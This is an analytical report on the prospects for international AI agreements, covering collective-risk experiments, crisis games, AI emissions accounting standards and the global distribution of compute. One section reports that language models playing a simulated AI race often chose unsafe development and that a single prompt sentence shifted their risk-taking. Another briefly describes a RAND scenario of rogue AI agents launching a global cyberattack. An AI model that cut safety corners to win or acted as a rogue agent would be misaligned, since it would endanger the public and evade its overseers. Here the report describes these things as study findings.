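The payoffs explain why inequality did harm. If everyone paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, a rich player ended with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid. A poor player could expect €14 either way, so the poor gained only if the rich paid more than an equal share. In successful groups the rich did so, until rich and poor players had each paid about €20 over the whole game. They also paid more early on, averaging €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed.

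If an AI standard required the same sacrifice from every country, those with little compute would be in the position of the game's poor players. But nobody in this game can overtake a player who holds back, so the result applies better to a limit on emissions than to a pause between rivals.

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), communication also did not change the behaviour of committed free riders, although groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected.

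### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Groups in Milinski's game know how much they need to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when groups don't know the amount. Each of 400 students, in groups of ten, could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Half the groups needed to buy 150 chips, while for the others a spinning wheel set the number between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. If a group bought too few, each member lost €15, or in some groups an unknown sum between €10 and €20.

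When students know how many chips are needed to prevent disaster and the others each buy their share of 15, a student who buys none saves €6 but loses €15.75. When the number is unknown, one more chip lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. Every chip also pays each member €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer, so a student gains by free riding, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

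Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of them binding.

| Unknown to the players | Average target proposed | Total pledged | Total bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Number of chips required | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
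| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who did not know the requirement promised slightly more than the others but delivered about half as much. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. Two groups failed even though they knew the requirement, each because a single student bought far less than promised.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, so fear of reaching that point is unlikely to hold an agreement together. A known threshold worked in the laboratory because crossing it brought on the loss, which would not be true of a precise limit that negotiators wrote into a release rule, such as an amount of training compute. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, supports the prediction that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty is below a certain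 level and fails above it. If that holds for AI, better safety tests might do little for cooperation until they reduced the uncertainty below that level.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend agreements that become more valuable to each member as others join, such as some technical standards. A common method of counting emissions might qualify, since comparable figures become more useful as more companies publish them.

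### Whether reviewing pledges changes what people do

Under pledge and review, the parties choose their own commitments and periodically compare progress, without penalties. The Paris climate agreement largely works this way. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, isolated the effect of the review. They gave 195 students 20 chips each and had them play in groups of five. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the risk of this loss by two percentage points, so 100 chips removed it.

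The groups first chose a target, then made individual pledges, then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools, and everyone saw the averages. They graded after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end, depending on the version. Grades did not affect earnings.

Review raised targets and pledges much more reliably than contributions. Students who expected a review before or after the contributions proposed targets about 13 chips higher than students who expected none, and their pledges were also somewhat higher. When the review came before or during the contributions, contributions did not differ significantly from those in groups without review. When it came at the end, contributions were 19% higher and the average risk of disaster fell from 84% to 62%, but a difference of this size could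 have arisen by chance (P = 0.112). In every version, the average contribution was below the average pledge, which was below the target.

Free riders accounted for much of the difference between groups. Eleven groups contributed at least 75 chips, and only one included a player who had put in five chips or fewer at the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had 1.7 such players on average, and other players cut their contributions after seeing the free riders' choices.

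These students saw exactly what each player had given, in the same unit, at no cost and with no possibility of concealment, which is better information than any climate negotiator has. A common standard for AI emissions would at best give governments the same kind of information, and the experiment suggests that they would then announce more than they delivered. Pledge and review may work better under different bargaining rules. In the laboratory, contributions have risen when pledges take effect only once everyone has accepted them, a rule that lets players test each other's willingness without risk.

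An agreement can be supplemented with a penalty, such as tying cooperation on trade to cooperation on a shared problem. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) tested this approach, which is related to Nordhaus's climate club. In theory, the link at best creates a coordination game, in which players may still settle on the bad outcome. In the laboratory, it helped or hurt depending on how the gains from trade compared with the gains from solving the shared problem. Governments that made access to chips conditional on an AI agreement would therefore risk a working trade relationship.

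### People in an AI race

None of these games has a winner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with a competition closer to the models of corner-cutting. Han also led the work on one of those models. The paper analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, 44% of them South African. Each played a company racing against one other and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

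The company in front won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds it had played Unsafe. That maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. For a race of nine rounds, the average length, the rules imply these expected scores:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One plays Unsafe once, the other never |
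|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 9 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 103 and 9 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 99 and 9 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if both stay safe, but a player who plays a single unsafe round wins the whole prize from a rival who plays none.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Unsafe play was no less common when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. The rival's last move did predict their choices. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

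The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (P = 0.048) and not significant in another (P = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

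Players in the experiment also behaved very differently from a model's predictions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evolutionary model built for this game, at its main setting, predicts Unsafe play 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% of the time when it is 90%. Real players did not switch in this way. Fernández Domingos and Han get a closer fit by assuming much noisier choices, a setting they chose after seeing the data.

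The finding that carelessness tends to provoke carelessness is useful for an agreement on release, because a rule that gave each developer good evidence of its rivals' caution might interrupt that cycle. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency, monitoring and commitments for this purpose, but their game included no treaty or inspectors. Players could already see each other's past moves perfectly, and they still chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The game also leaves out shared catastrophe. A setback hurts only the company that suffers it, so players had no reason to worry about a rival's recklessness except that they might lose the race.

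### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues used seven language models as a cheap substitute for human players in the same two-player game. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17% of the first five rounds, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 22% and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. GPT-5.4-nano's rate, 54%, was closest to the human rate. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

Even a model that matches the human average may be a poor stand-in for people. Human players ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range. People and Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to the opponent's last move, whereas GPT-5-nano responded mainly to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the level of risk.

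A sentence in the prompt about the executive in charge could change a model's behaviour more than the state of the race did. In races of three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading. This fell to 6% when the prompt described a cautious executive and rose to 63% when it described a risk-loving one. Without a description, the model took more risks when last than when leading, but with the risk-loving executive this pattern reversed.

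Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The test did not cover the seven models in the main comparison, and larger models may do much better. Still, a researcher who used simulated players to predict how states would react to a release standard could get almost any answer by changing the model or the prompt.

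### Officials in a simulated crisis

Crisis games are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but their players are more like the real decision-makers. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of games in which participants imagine that they are advising the US president on an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises on one scenario from the series, with 119 participants drawn from senior officials, analysts and subject experts.

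The scenario closest to an arms race is Two Moonshots. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran it six times for an earlier *Infinite Potential* report. Participants first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company says it has reached AGI and wants government support.

The participants' advice depended on what they believed about the technology. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who put safety risks first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with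 Beijing. Six runs are too few to estimate how often officials would choose each course, but the reasoning matches the models in which a pause requires both sides to fear disaster enough.

Emissions standards did poorly in this setting, where participants often proposed more capital investment and looser energy regulation to remove the bottlenecks holding back American companies. A government that had signed a cap on AI emissions would be tempted to do the same just when the cap began to constrain its companies. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims for itself, including whether a system was AGI. Inspectors under a release standard would need much the same expertise.

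In another RAND scenario, "Robot Insurgency", rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential*, the report on the exercise, found that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. An agreement could therefore break down without any cheating if one side mistook an accident for an attack.

The organisers of such games influence the result. In the RAND exercises a facilitator plays the national security adviser, staff present the courses of action, and China's moves in Two Moonshots are scripted. Such an exercise can show which arguments persuade American officials, but not how Beijing would answer an offer. Some other tabletop games start from the premise that one government already fears AI enough to seek a pause, which settles much of the question before play begins.

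### What people say they want

Surveys can reach far more people than a laboratory or a crisis game, but they record the opinions of people who have nothing at stake in their answers. The questionnaires and tests attached to the experiments make it possible to compare such answers with behaviour. In both the chip game with an unknown threshold and the AI race, people's attitudes to risk did not predict what they did. In the review experiment, students who pledged little almost always gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes very little. By analogy, weak public support for an AI agreement would be a more reliable guide to behaviour than strong support.

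Opinions about fairness also depend on who is asked. After the game with rich and poor players, Tavoni and colleagues asked whether the rich should have contributed more in the rounds that players controlled. Among the poor, 90% agreed, compared with 62% of the rich. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar bias when students graded themselves. Before any contributions, they gave themselves an average of 1.4, where 1 is the best mark, while their peers gave them 2.1. A poll could easily find majority support for sharing compute in a country that has little of it, but not in a country that would have to give some up, so a result from one country is weak evidence of the prospects for a treaty.

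The wording of a survey question matters for the same reason. Respondents who favour slowing AI development may be picturing everyone slowing down. The laboratory results suggest that their answers could change if the question added that a rival would carry on, since players in the AI race game most often gave up on safety under that condition.

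## How AI emissions are counted and how reliable the counts are

Governments lack the exact information about AI's emissions that every student in the pledge-and-review experiment had about the others' contributions. Most developers publish little about the energy their models use, and those that do publish choose what to count. Standards bodies are trying to change this. By late 2026 there were several methods for counting the emissions of a model or of a company that uses one, but these methods can give very different totals for the same work.

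### The ITU method

The most detailed method comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Its *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), known as L.1801, has been in force since February 2026. ITU developed it with the European standards body ETSI. In April, ETSI asked its members to vote on a technically equivalent text, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026).

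Both texts use life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from the mining of its materials to its disposal. The four stages are raw materials, production, use and end of life. Production includes designing, training and testing the model as well as making the hardware. Use covers deployment, answering users and any later retraining.

The term "embodied emissions" is ambiguous because the first training run counts as production. ETSI defines the term as all emissions outside the use stage, including those from the first training run. Most other methods use it only for emissions from making and disposing of hardware and buildings. Developers who follow L.1801 must report training separately, which limits the confusion.

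To compare two systems, an assessor also needs a functional unit, meaning a quantity to divide the emissions by. For a chatbot, ETSI suggests a number of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, with separate figures for the prompt, the answer and any hidden reasoning. The unit should also specify quality, but ETSI's example for text leaves it out because the drafters could not decide whether quality meant readable, grammatical, interesting or free of invented facts. A model that pads its answers can therefore have the same emissions per token as one that answers in a sentence, even though it emits more per answer.

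The choice of functional unit affects the system boundary. ETSI gives the example of a refrigerator that can run normally or use AI to adjust its cooling. The assessor includes the AI if the functional unit is ten years of cold storage in AI mode, but not if it is ten years in normal mode.

Cut-off rules let the assessor ignore minor processes, as long as they are also minor in total. Allocation rules for shared emissions assign a data centre's emissions to its users in proportion to the energy or time they use, and spread a foundation model's training emissions over its expected use and the models that others adapt from it. ETSI suggests download counts as one guide to a model's popularity, but models offered only as a service have no downloads, and their developers usually keep usage figures secret.

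L.1801 also covers second-order effects, meaning changes in what users do because they have AI. For example, programmers with an AI assistant may run fewer web searches but need more time to test code. Higher-order effects come later and include rebound effects and new products that the code makes possible. The assessor has to compare these effects with what the user did before, and keeps the result separate from the system's own footprint.

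This separation matters because experts disagree about whether such effects will raise or lower emissions. A company that could subtract predicted savings from its footprint could report very different totals depending on which prediction it used. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reports that Al Gore cited a prediction by the economist Nicholas Stern that advanced AI would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 6 to 9% by 2030. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites modelling in which AI's effect on carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 ranges from an 11% increase to a 1.4% decrease.

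L.1801 applies to individual AI systems and excludes national and global totals. In November 2025 ITU registered a separate project on these totals, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with a target date of November 2026. According to the project summary, existing estimates lack a robust methodology. The project's listed supporters are Nokia, Orange, China Unicom and CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. European and Chinese organisations can evidently work together on counting, but the list includes no American company, a serious gap for any limit that must cover the United States.

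### Rival standards

ETSI lists several other efforts, including a European draft called "Frugal AI" and a project at the engineering association IEEE. Bistline and colleagues found more than a dozen working groups that claim to be developing standards for AI emissions, but no standard in wide use.

The simplest of the alternatives is Software Carbon Intensity, a formula from the Green Software Foundation that is also an international standard:

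(*E* × *I* + *M*) / *R*

*E* is the electricity used, *I* the emissions per unit of electricity on the local grid, *M* a share of the hardware's embodied emissions, and *R* the functional unit. Under the default values that Bistline and colleagues propose for a large cloud provider, generating a million tokens takes 0.96 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 1.06 kWh with cooling and other overhead. At the US average of 341 grams per kWh, this produces 360 grams of emissions, and hardware adds 17, for a score of 377 grams per million tokens. The foundation ratified a version of the score for AI in 2025. It sets out how customers should structure their emissions accounts but does not require developers to disclose anything.

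Companies usually calculate their emissions with the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol. Scope 1 covers fuel that a company burns itself, scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain. The power for a chatbot is therefore scope 2 for the company that runs the data centre and scope 3 for a bank that pays to use the chatbot. Companies report scope 2 in two ways. A location-based count is based on the mix of power sources on the local grid, and a market-based count takes into account the clean power the company has contracted to buy.

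| | L.1801 | Software Carbon Intensity | GHG Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An AI system | A piece of software | A company |
| Result | Emissions per functional unit over all or part of the life cycle | Emissions per functional unit | Total emissions for a year |
| Electricity | Market-based if known, otherwise location-based | Local grid only | Both counts |

### One training run in three countries

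The training run for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, shows how much these choices matter. According to Meta, each chip drew up to 700 watts. At that power, the run's 30.84 million chip-hours come to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues put the total at 21.5 GWh. Emissions equal the electricity used times the carbon intensity of the grid. Meta calculated the American figure below, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimated the other two.

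| Location | Implied grams per kWh | Tonnes emitted | Runs possible under a cap of 8,930 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 414 | 8,930 | 1 |
| Sweden | 35 | 750 | 11.9 |
| India | 683 | 14,737 | 0.6 |

The estimate also depends on the choice of grid data. With the US average of 341 grams that Bistline and colleagues use, the estimate for the American run would be about 7,400 tonnes.

According to Bistline and colleagues, Meta's figures exclude cooling, hardware manufacture, and the parts of each server other than the chips. Meta's documentation mentions an adjustment for data-centre efficiency, but none is visible in the electricity figure, which uses the chip's bare rating of 700 watts. If the rest of the server takes 15% of its power, and cooling and other overhead add 10%, as Bistline and colleagues consider roughly typical, the run used about 28 GWh. However, 700 watts is the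 chip's maximum power draw, and chips don't always run at that level.

Manufacturing emissions can be estimated in the same way. Bistline and colleagues assume 164 kilograms of emissions for each chip, a four-year life and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, the run used up the working lives of about 1,760 chips. Including servers, networks and buildings brings manufacturing emissions to between 360 and 400 tonnes. This would add about 4% to the American total but roughly 50% to the Swedish one, so whether a standard counts hardware matters more where the grid is cleaner.

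The figures also exclude answering users' queries and the experiments and abandoned runs that come before a final training run. Bistline and colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI, whose analysis of share-offering documents found that final training runs account for less than half of developers' research computing. If that holds for Llama, Meta used more than twice as much computing to develop it as the table shows.

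The same run produced no emissions on a market-based count because Meta matches all its electricity use with renewable energy, according to a copy of the documentation in NVIDIA's software catalogue. Since market-based data is preferred under L.1801, a developer could follow the standard and report only the hardware and other non-electrical emissions.

Even specialists can misread these disclosures. Bistline and colleagues report that training a later model, Llama 3.3 70B, emitted 11,390 tonnes and took 7 million chip-hours. That would mean emissions of more than 2,300 grams per kWh, over twice those of a typical coal plant. Meta's table for Llama 3.1 shows that 11,390 tonnes is the total for three models. The 70-billion-parameter model in that table, which also took 7 million chip-hours, accounted for 2,040 tonnes. The mistake has little effect on their later estimates, because they assume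 10,000 tonnes for a frontier model, which is close to the 8,930 tonnes for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

A location-based cap would favour developers who can train in places with plenty of hydroelectric or nuclear power. A company with data centres in several countries could move its training to Sweden, but an Indian laboratory relying on its national grid would have to stop after three-fifths of a run. China's grid burns more coal than America's, so equal caps would allow Chinese developers less computing if both sides trained at home. China's government would then have reason to refuse the cap or demand a larger allowance. A market-based cap would favour whoever could afford the most clean-power contracts, and Meta's training would have used none of its allowance.

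### Contracted clean power and on-site gas

Market-based counts are controversial because companies usually match their electricity use with clean power over a whole year. Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) every hour, or 2,400 a day, and its owner buys 2,400 MWh of solar power a day, all generated during ten hours of daylight. On an annual count, the data centre's electricity is emission-free. On an hourly count, solar covers only 1,000 MWh of its daily use, and the other 1,400 MWh come from the grid at night, producing about 480 tonnes of emissions a day at the US average intensity.

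The GHG Protocol proposes to close this gap. According to the law firm Linklaters, a clean-power certificate would count only towards electricity used in the hour when the power was generated, and only if the power came from a grid that could plausibly deliver it. The proposal also includes exemptions for smaller organisations, protection for existing contracts and a phase-in over several years.

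Companies still disliked hourly matching. Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* reported that 22% of all respondents to the consultation strongly favoured it, but only 12% of businesses did. Opponents worried that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy and would be hard to administer and audit. Trellis expected a compromise. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* reported in July 2026 that a second consultation would follow later that year and the new standard in 2027.

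Hourly records are technically possible. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google uses more detailed certificates to track its clean energy by the hour. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has made it optional for now to match clean energy to electricity use hour by hour. But its new rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely the two match, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). This resembles a pledge with a review, since companies would have to disclose any gap but would not be required to close it.

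Clean-power contracts also leave other emissions untouched. Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power, but its emissions still rose, according to Holder (2026), in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*. Clean power is also scarce. A former Schneider Electric executive told Trellis that demand from data-centre companies was pushing up the price of solar and wind contracts, and that fewer businesses were signing them. A standard that rewards such contracts could add competition for clean electricity to the existing competition for chips.

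Estimates based on the grid's average mix miss the power generated by gas turbines at data centres, because it never passes through the public grid. Bistline and colleagues report that about 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is to have its own generation, and that gas will power nearly three-quarters of this. If the operator owns the turbines, the emissions normally belong in scope 1. If another company owns them and sells the power under contract, there is no settled way to assign the emissions to the customers who use the AI.

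### What $100,000 of AI use emits

Most companies buy AI rather than train it. The August 2026 framework gives these customers three ways to estimate their emissions, depending on what data they have. Its example is a small financial company that spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model and uses 17.6 billion tokens. Bistline, who led the framework, works at Watershed, which sells carbon-accounting software.

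| Method | What the customer needs to know | Estimated tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | The invoice | 13.4 |
| Activity, simplified | Total tokens | 9.1 |
| Activity, detailed | Input and output tokens, region | 5.4 location-based, 3.7 market-based |
| Provider | The developer's own figures | 4.5 location-based, 3.2 market-based |

The spending method multiplies the bill by 0.134 kilograms per dollar, an average for the whole American data-processing and hosting industry. This overstates emissions here, because a frontier model costs a lot relative to the electricity it uses. The method would understate emissions for a heavily subsidised service.

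The detailed activity method starts with the company's token counts. Its 13.2 billion input tokens take 0.32 kWh per million. Its 4.4 billion output tokens take three times as much per million, because a model processes a prompt all at once but generates its answer one token at a time. Together they need about 8,450 kWh, which overhead raises to 12,250 kWh. On the eastern United States grid, this produces about 3.5 tonnes of emissions. Training adds 1.8 tonnes, and hardware accounts for most of the rest.

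The provider method should be the most accurate, but in this example it relies on a proxy, Google's published figures for the energy use and emissions of a median text prompt in its Gemini apps. Nobody can link those figures to a particular customer, model or region.

The training estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. Bistline and colleagues divide an assumed 10,000 tonnes by an assumed 100 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime, but no frontier developer discloses its lifetime token count. At 10 trillion tokens, training would make up 83% of the footprint and the detailed estimate would rise to about 21 tonnes. At 1,000 trillion, training would make up 5% and the estimate would fall to about 3.8 tonnes. The token count therefore affects the estimate more than the choice among the three methods does, which is a good reason to report training on a separate line, as the framework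 recommends.

The framework and L.1801 also appear to differ on distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Bistline and colleagues count the emissions from generating this output toward the small model, but count the large model's training emissions only toward the large model. ETSI's text calls for allocation whenever knowledge passes from one model to another, which seems to assign the small model a share of those training emissions. Under the first rule, a developer that caught up by distilling a rival's model would report much lower emissions than the rival.

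### Why benchmarks overstate energy use

Researchers without access to a company's data centres often run an open-weight model on their own hardware and measure the electricity it uses. Bistline and colleagues cite a 2026 study in the journal *Joule*, by Felipe Oviedo and colleagues, which found that such benchmarks overstate the energy used to answer users by a factor of 4 to 20.

Most of the error comes from testing one request at a time. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes about as much energy for one user as for many. Commercial services process many requests together, so each request uses only a share of that energy. They also save energy by storing and reusing earlier calculations, using a small model to draft text for the large one to check, and designing software and hardware to work together. An outside estimate cited by Bistline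 and colleagues put a medium-length Gemini prompt at 1.6 to 2.2 watt-hours, while Google's own median was 0.24.

Some omissions make the counts too low. One widely used benchmark leaves out cooling and other overhead, which can add between 25% and 100% to its figure. Many studies also leave out machines kept idle to handle peak demand.

Energy figures for the median prompt can also be misleading. Reasoning models use about 30 times as much energy on average as ordinary ones, and an AI agent may call a model 50 times or more to complete one request. A developer could report that its median prompt used less energy while its total electricity use rose, which would be a rebound effect.

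Bistline and colleagues argue that developers should disclose more because the true figures would usually be lower than outsiders' estimates. But developers have reasons to hesitate. Energy per token shows how efficiently a company runs its models, and the number of tokens a model handles over its lifetime shows how popular it is. A location-based emissions figure for training also reveals how much computing was used, since anyone who knows the grid's carbon intensity can work back from Meta's 8,930 tonnes to roughly 30 million chip-hours. Rivals can learn nothing from a market-based figure of zero, but neither can inspectors who might treat high energy use as a sign of hidden training.

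### Counting data centres from outside

*The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026), by the study's senior author, describes how a Harvard team estimated emissions without company data. The team listed 403 data centres in the United States of the largest class, "hyperscale", and checked each against satellite images. The researchers could not observe how heavily the data centres were used, so they modelled a range of usage levels for May 2024 to April 2025. They then assigned each data centre the mix of power plants in its region.

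Their study, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, estimates that the centres used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity (range 68 to 99) and produced 25.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide (range 21 to 31 million), about as much as Denmark. Fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the electricity. Virginia had 142 of the centres, which used about a quarter of the electricity.

Dominici told Borenstein and McDermott that the estimate was two to three times what previous studies had shown. The earlier studies were not necessarily wrong, because the last peer-reviewed estimate, 10.5 million tons, used data from 2018 and the industry has grown enormously since then. Several outside experts told the reporters that the new results were realistic and that modelling was reasonable given how little companies disclose.

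The study measures whole data centres, which host ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Because it relies on regional grid data, it probably misses gas burned on site. It also covers only part of the industry. By its count, the 403 centres used about 1.8% of American electricity, while Bistline and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 5% for all data centres in 2025, rising to between 9% and 17% by 2030.

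In the best-known global projection, made in 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected data centres to use about 945 TWh of electricity in 2030. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues attribute all of this to AI, although the projection covers data centres of every kind. They calculate that generating this electricity would produce about 447 million tonnes of emissions at today's average carbon intensity. Cleaner grids would emit less for the same electricity, so the figure indicates the scale of the problem but does not forecast AI's emissions.

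### What the law requires and what companies disclose

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring information. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how much energy a model consumes, and may estimate this from the computing power used if they have no measurements. They must give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. To calculate emissions from the energy figure, a regulator would still have to find out where the model was trained. Energy use can also help determine whether a model poses a "systemic risk", which brings further obligations.

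A separate EU law, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and share of renewable power every year. The public sees totals rather than the figures for each site, and operators don't have to say how much of the load is AI. The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, and neither law limits emissions.

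Elsewhere, disclosure is mostly voluntary. In Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, the vast majority of frontier models came with no meaningful environmental information. The companies that do publish cover different things:

| Company | What it publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chip-hours and emissions from training its Llama models | Use, hardware and experiments |
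| Google | Energy and emissions of a median Gemini text prompt | Training, and figures for each model and region |
| Amazon | Cloud customers' emissions by service and region, with outside verification | Emissions per token |
| Microsoft | Company totals and a dashboard for cloud customers | A separate figure for AI |

Emissions figures are hard to interpret even when a company publishes them regularly, as Meta does. Meta's Llama 4 documentation, as quoted by the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, gives location-based training emissions of 1,999 tonnes, compared with 11,390 tonnes for the three Llama 3.1 models. Without matching figures for experiments and use, these totals don't show whether Meta's AI emissions fell.

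### Good enough for a standard, a cap or a tax?

The counts are good enough for a shared reporting standard. L.1801 shows that negotiators can agree on a method, and the main disputes can be handled by reporting separate figures for location-based and market-based electricity, for training and use, and for energy and emissions. How well this works depends largely on whether users apply L.1801 in the same way, because it lets them choose boundaries and claim partial compliance if they justify the exceptions. The voluntary pledge launched at the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026 relies on environmental standards of this kind, so it will allow the same flexibility.

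A cap on the emissions of individual AI models would be premature. Developers could lower their reported totals by changing how many tokens they expect a model to serve or by counting only the final training run. A cap on whole data centres would be more practical, because operators already meter their electricity and fuel. But it would also restrict ordinary cloud services, and operators could make room for AI by moving other work elsewhere. Outside estimates like Harvard's could reveal a large breach, but with a margin of error of about 20% either way, they could not show whether a country had made a promised cut of 10%.

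A tax needs the least new accounting if governments levy it on fuel, whether power stations or data centres burn it, because nobody then has to decide which emissions belong to AI. A tax on AI services would depend on the disputed methods. At $100 a tonne, the company in Bistline's example would owe between $320 and $1,340 on its $100,000 bill, or about $2,100 under the most pessimistic assumption about training. These differences could matter to companies competing on price, but even the highest figure would add about 2% to the cost of using AI.

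## Who has computing power and what access schemes have delivered

The secrecy that makes AI's emissions hard to count also hides how much computing power each country and company has. Researchers estimate it either by looking up what cloud companies offer in each country or by tracing chips from the factory. The two methods lead to very different conclusions about what a standard for "equitable access" would have to share out.

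### Counting places and counting chips

In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu surveyed nine American, Chinese and European cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of the 225 regions they found, 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in only 33 countries, and nine of those countries had chips only for running finished models, not for training them. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

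Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of compute sovereignty based on where the data centres are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. The European Union does well only on location. According to The Decoder, it hosts 27 of the 132 regions surveyed, but European companies run only six of the 132, while American companies run 87 and Chinese companies 39. The American company Nvidia supplies most of the chips. The survey leaves out small local providers, which may matter a lot in their home markets.

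Counting regions gives a site with a few hundred chips the same weight as one with hundreds of thousands. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* names this as the method's main limitation. The research group Epoch AI instead uses customs records to estimate how many chips each country has. These records work well because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

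| Measure | United States | China | European Union or European firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by location | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| The same regions, by operator's nationality | 66% | 30% | 5% |
| Computing power added since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | part of the remaining 18% |

The American lead is growing. The US share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch estimate, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but a smaller share of computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

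Ownership of computing power is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to the 72% above only by coincidence, since these companies also own data centres abroad and other companies own some in the United States.

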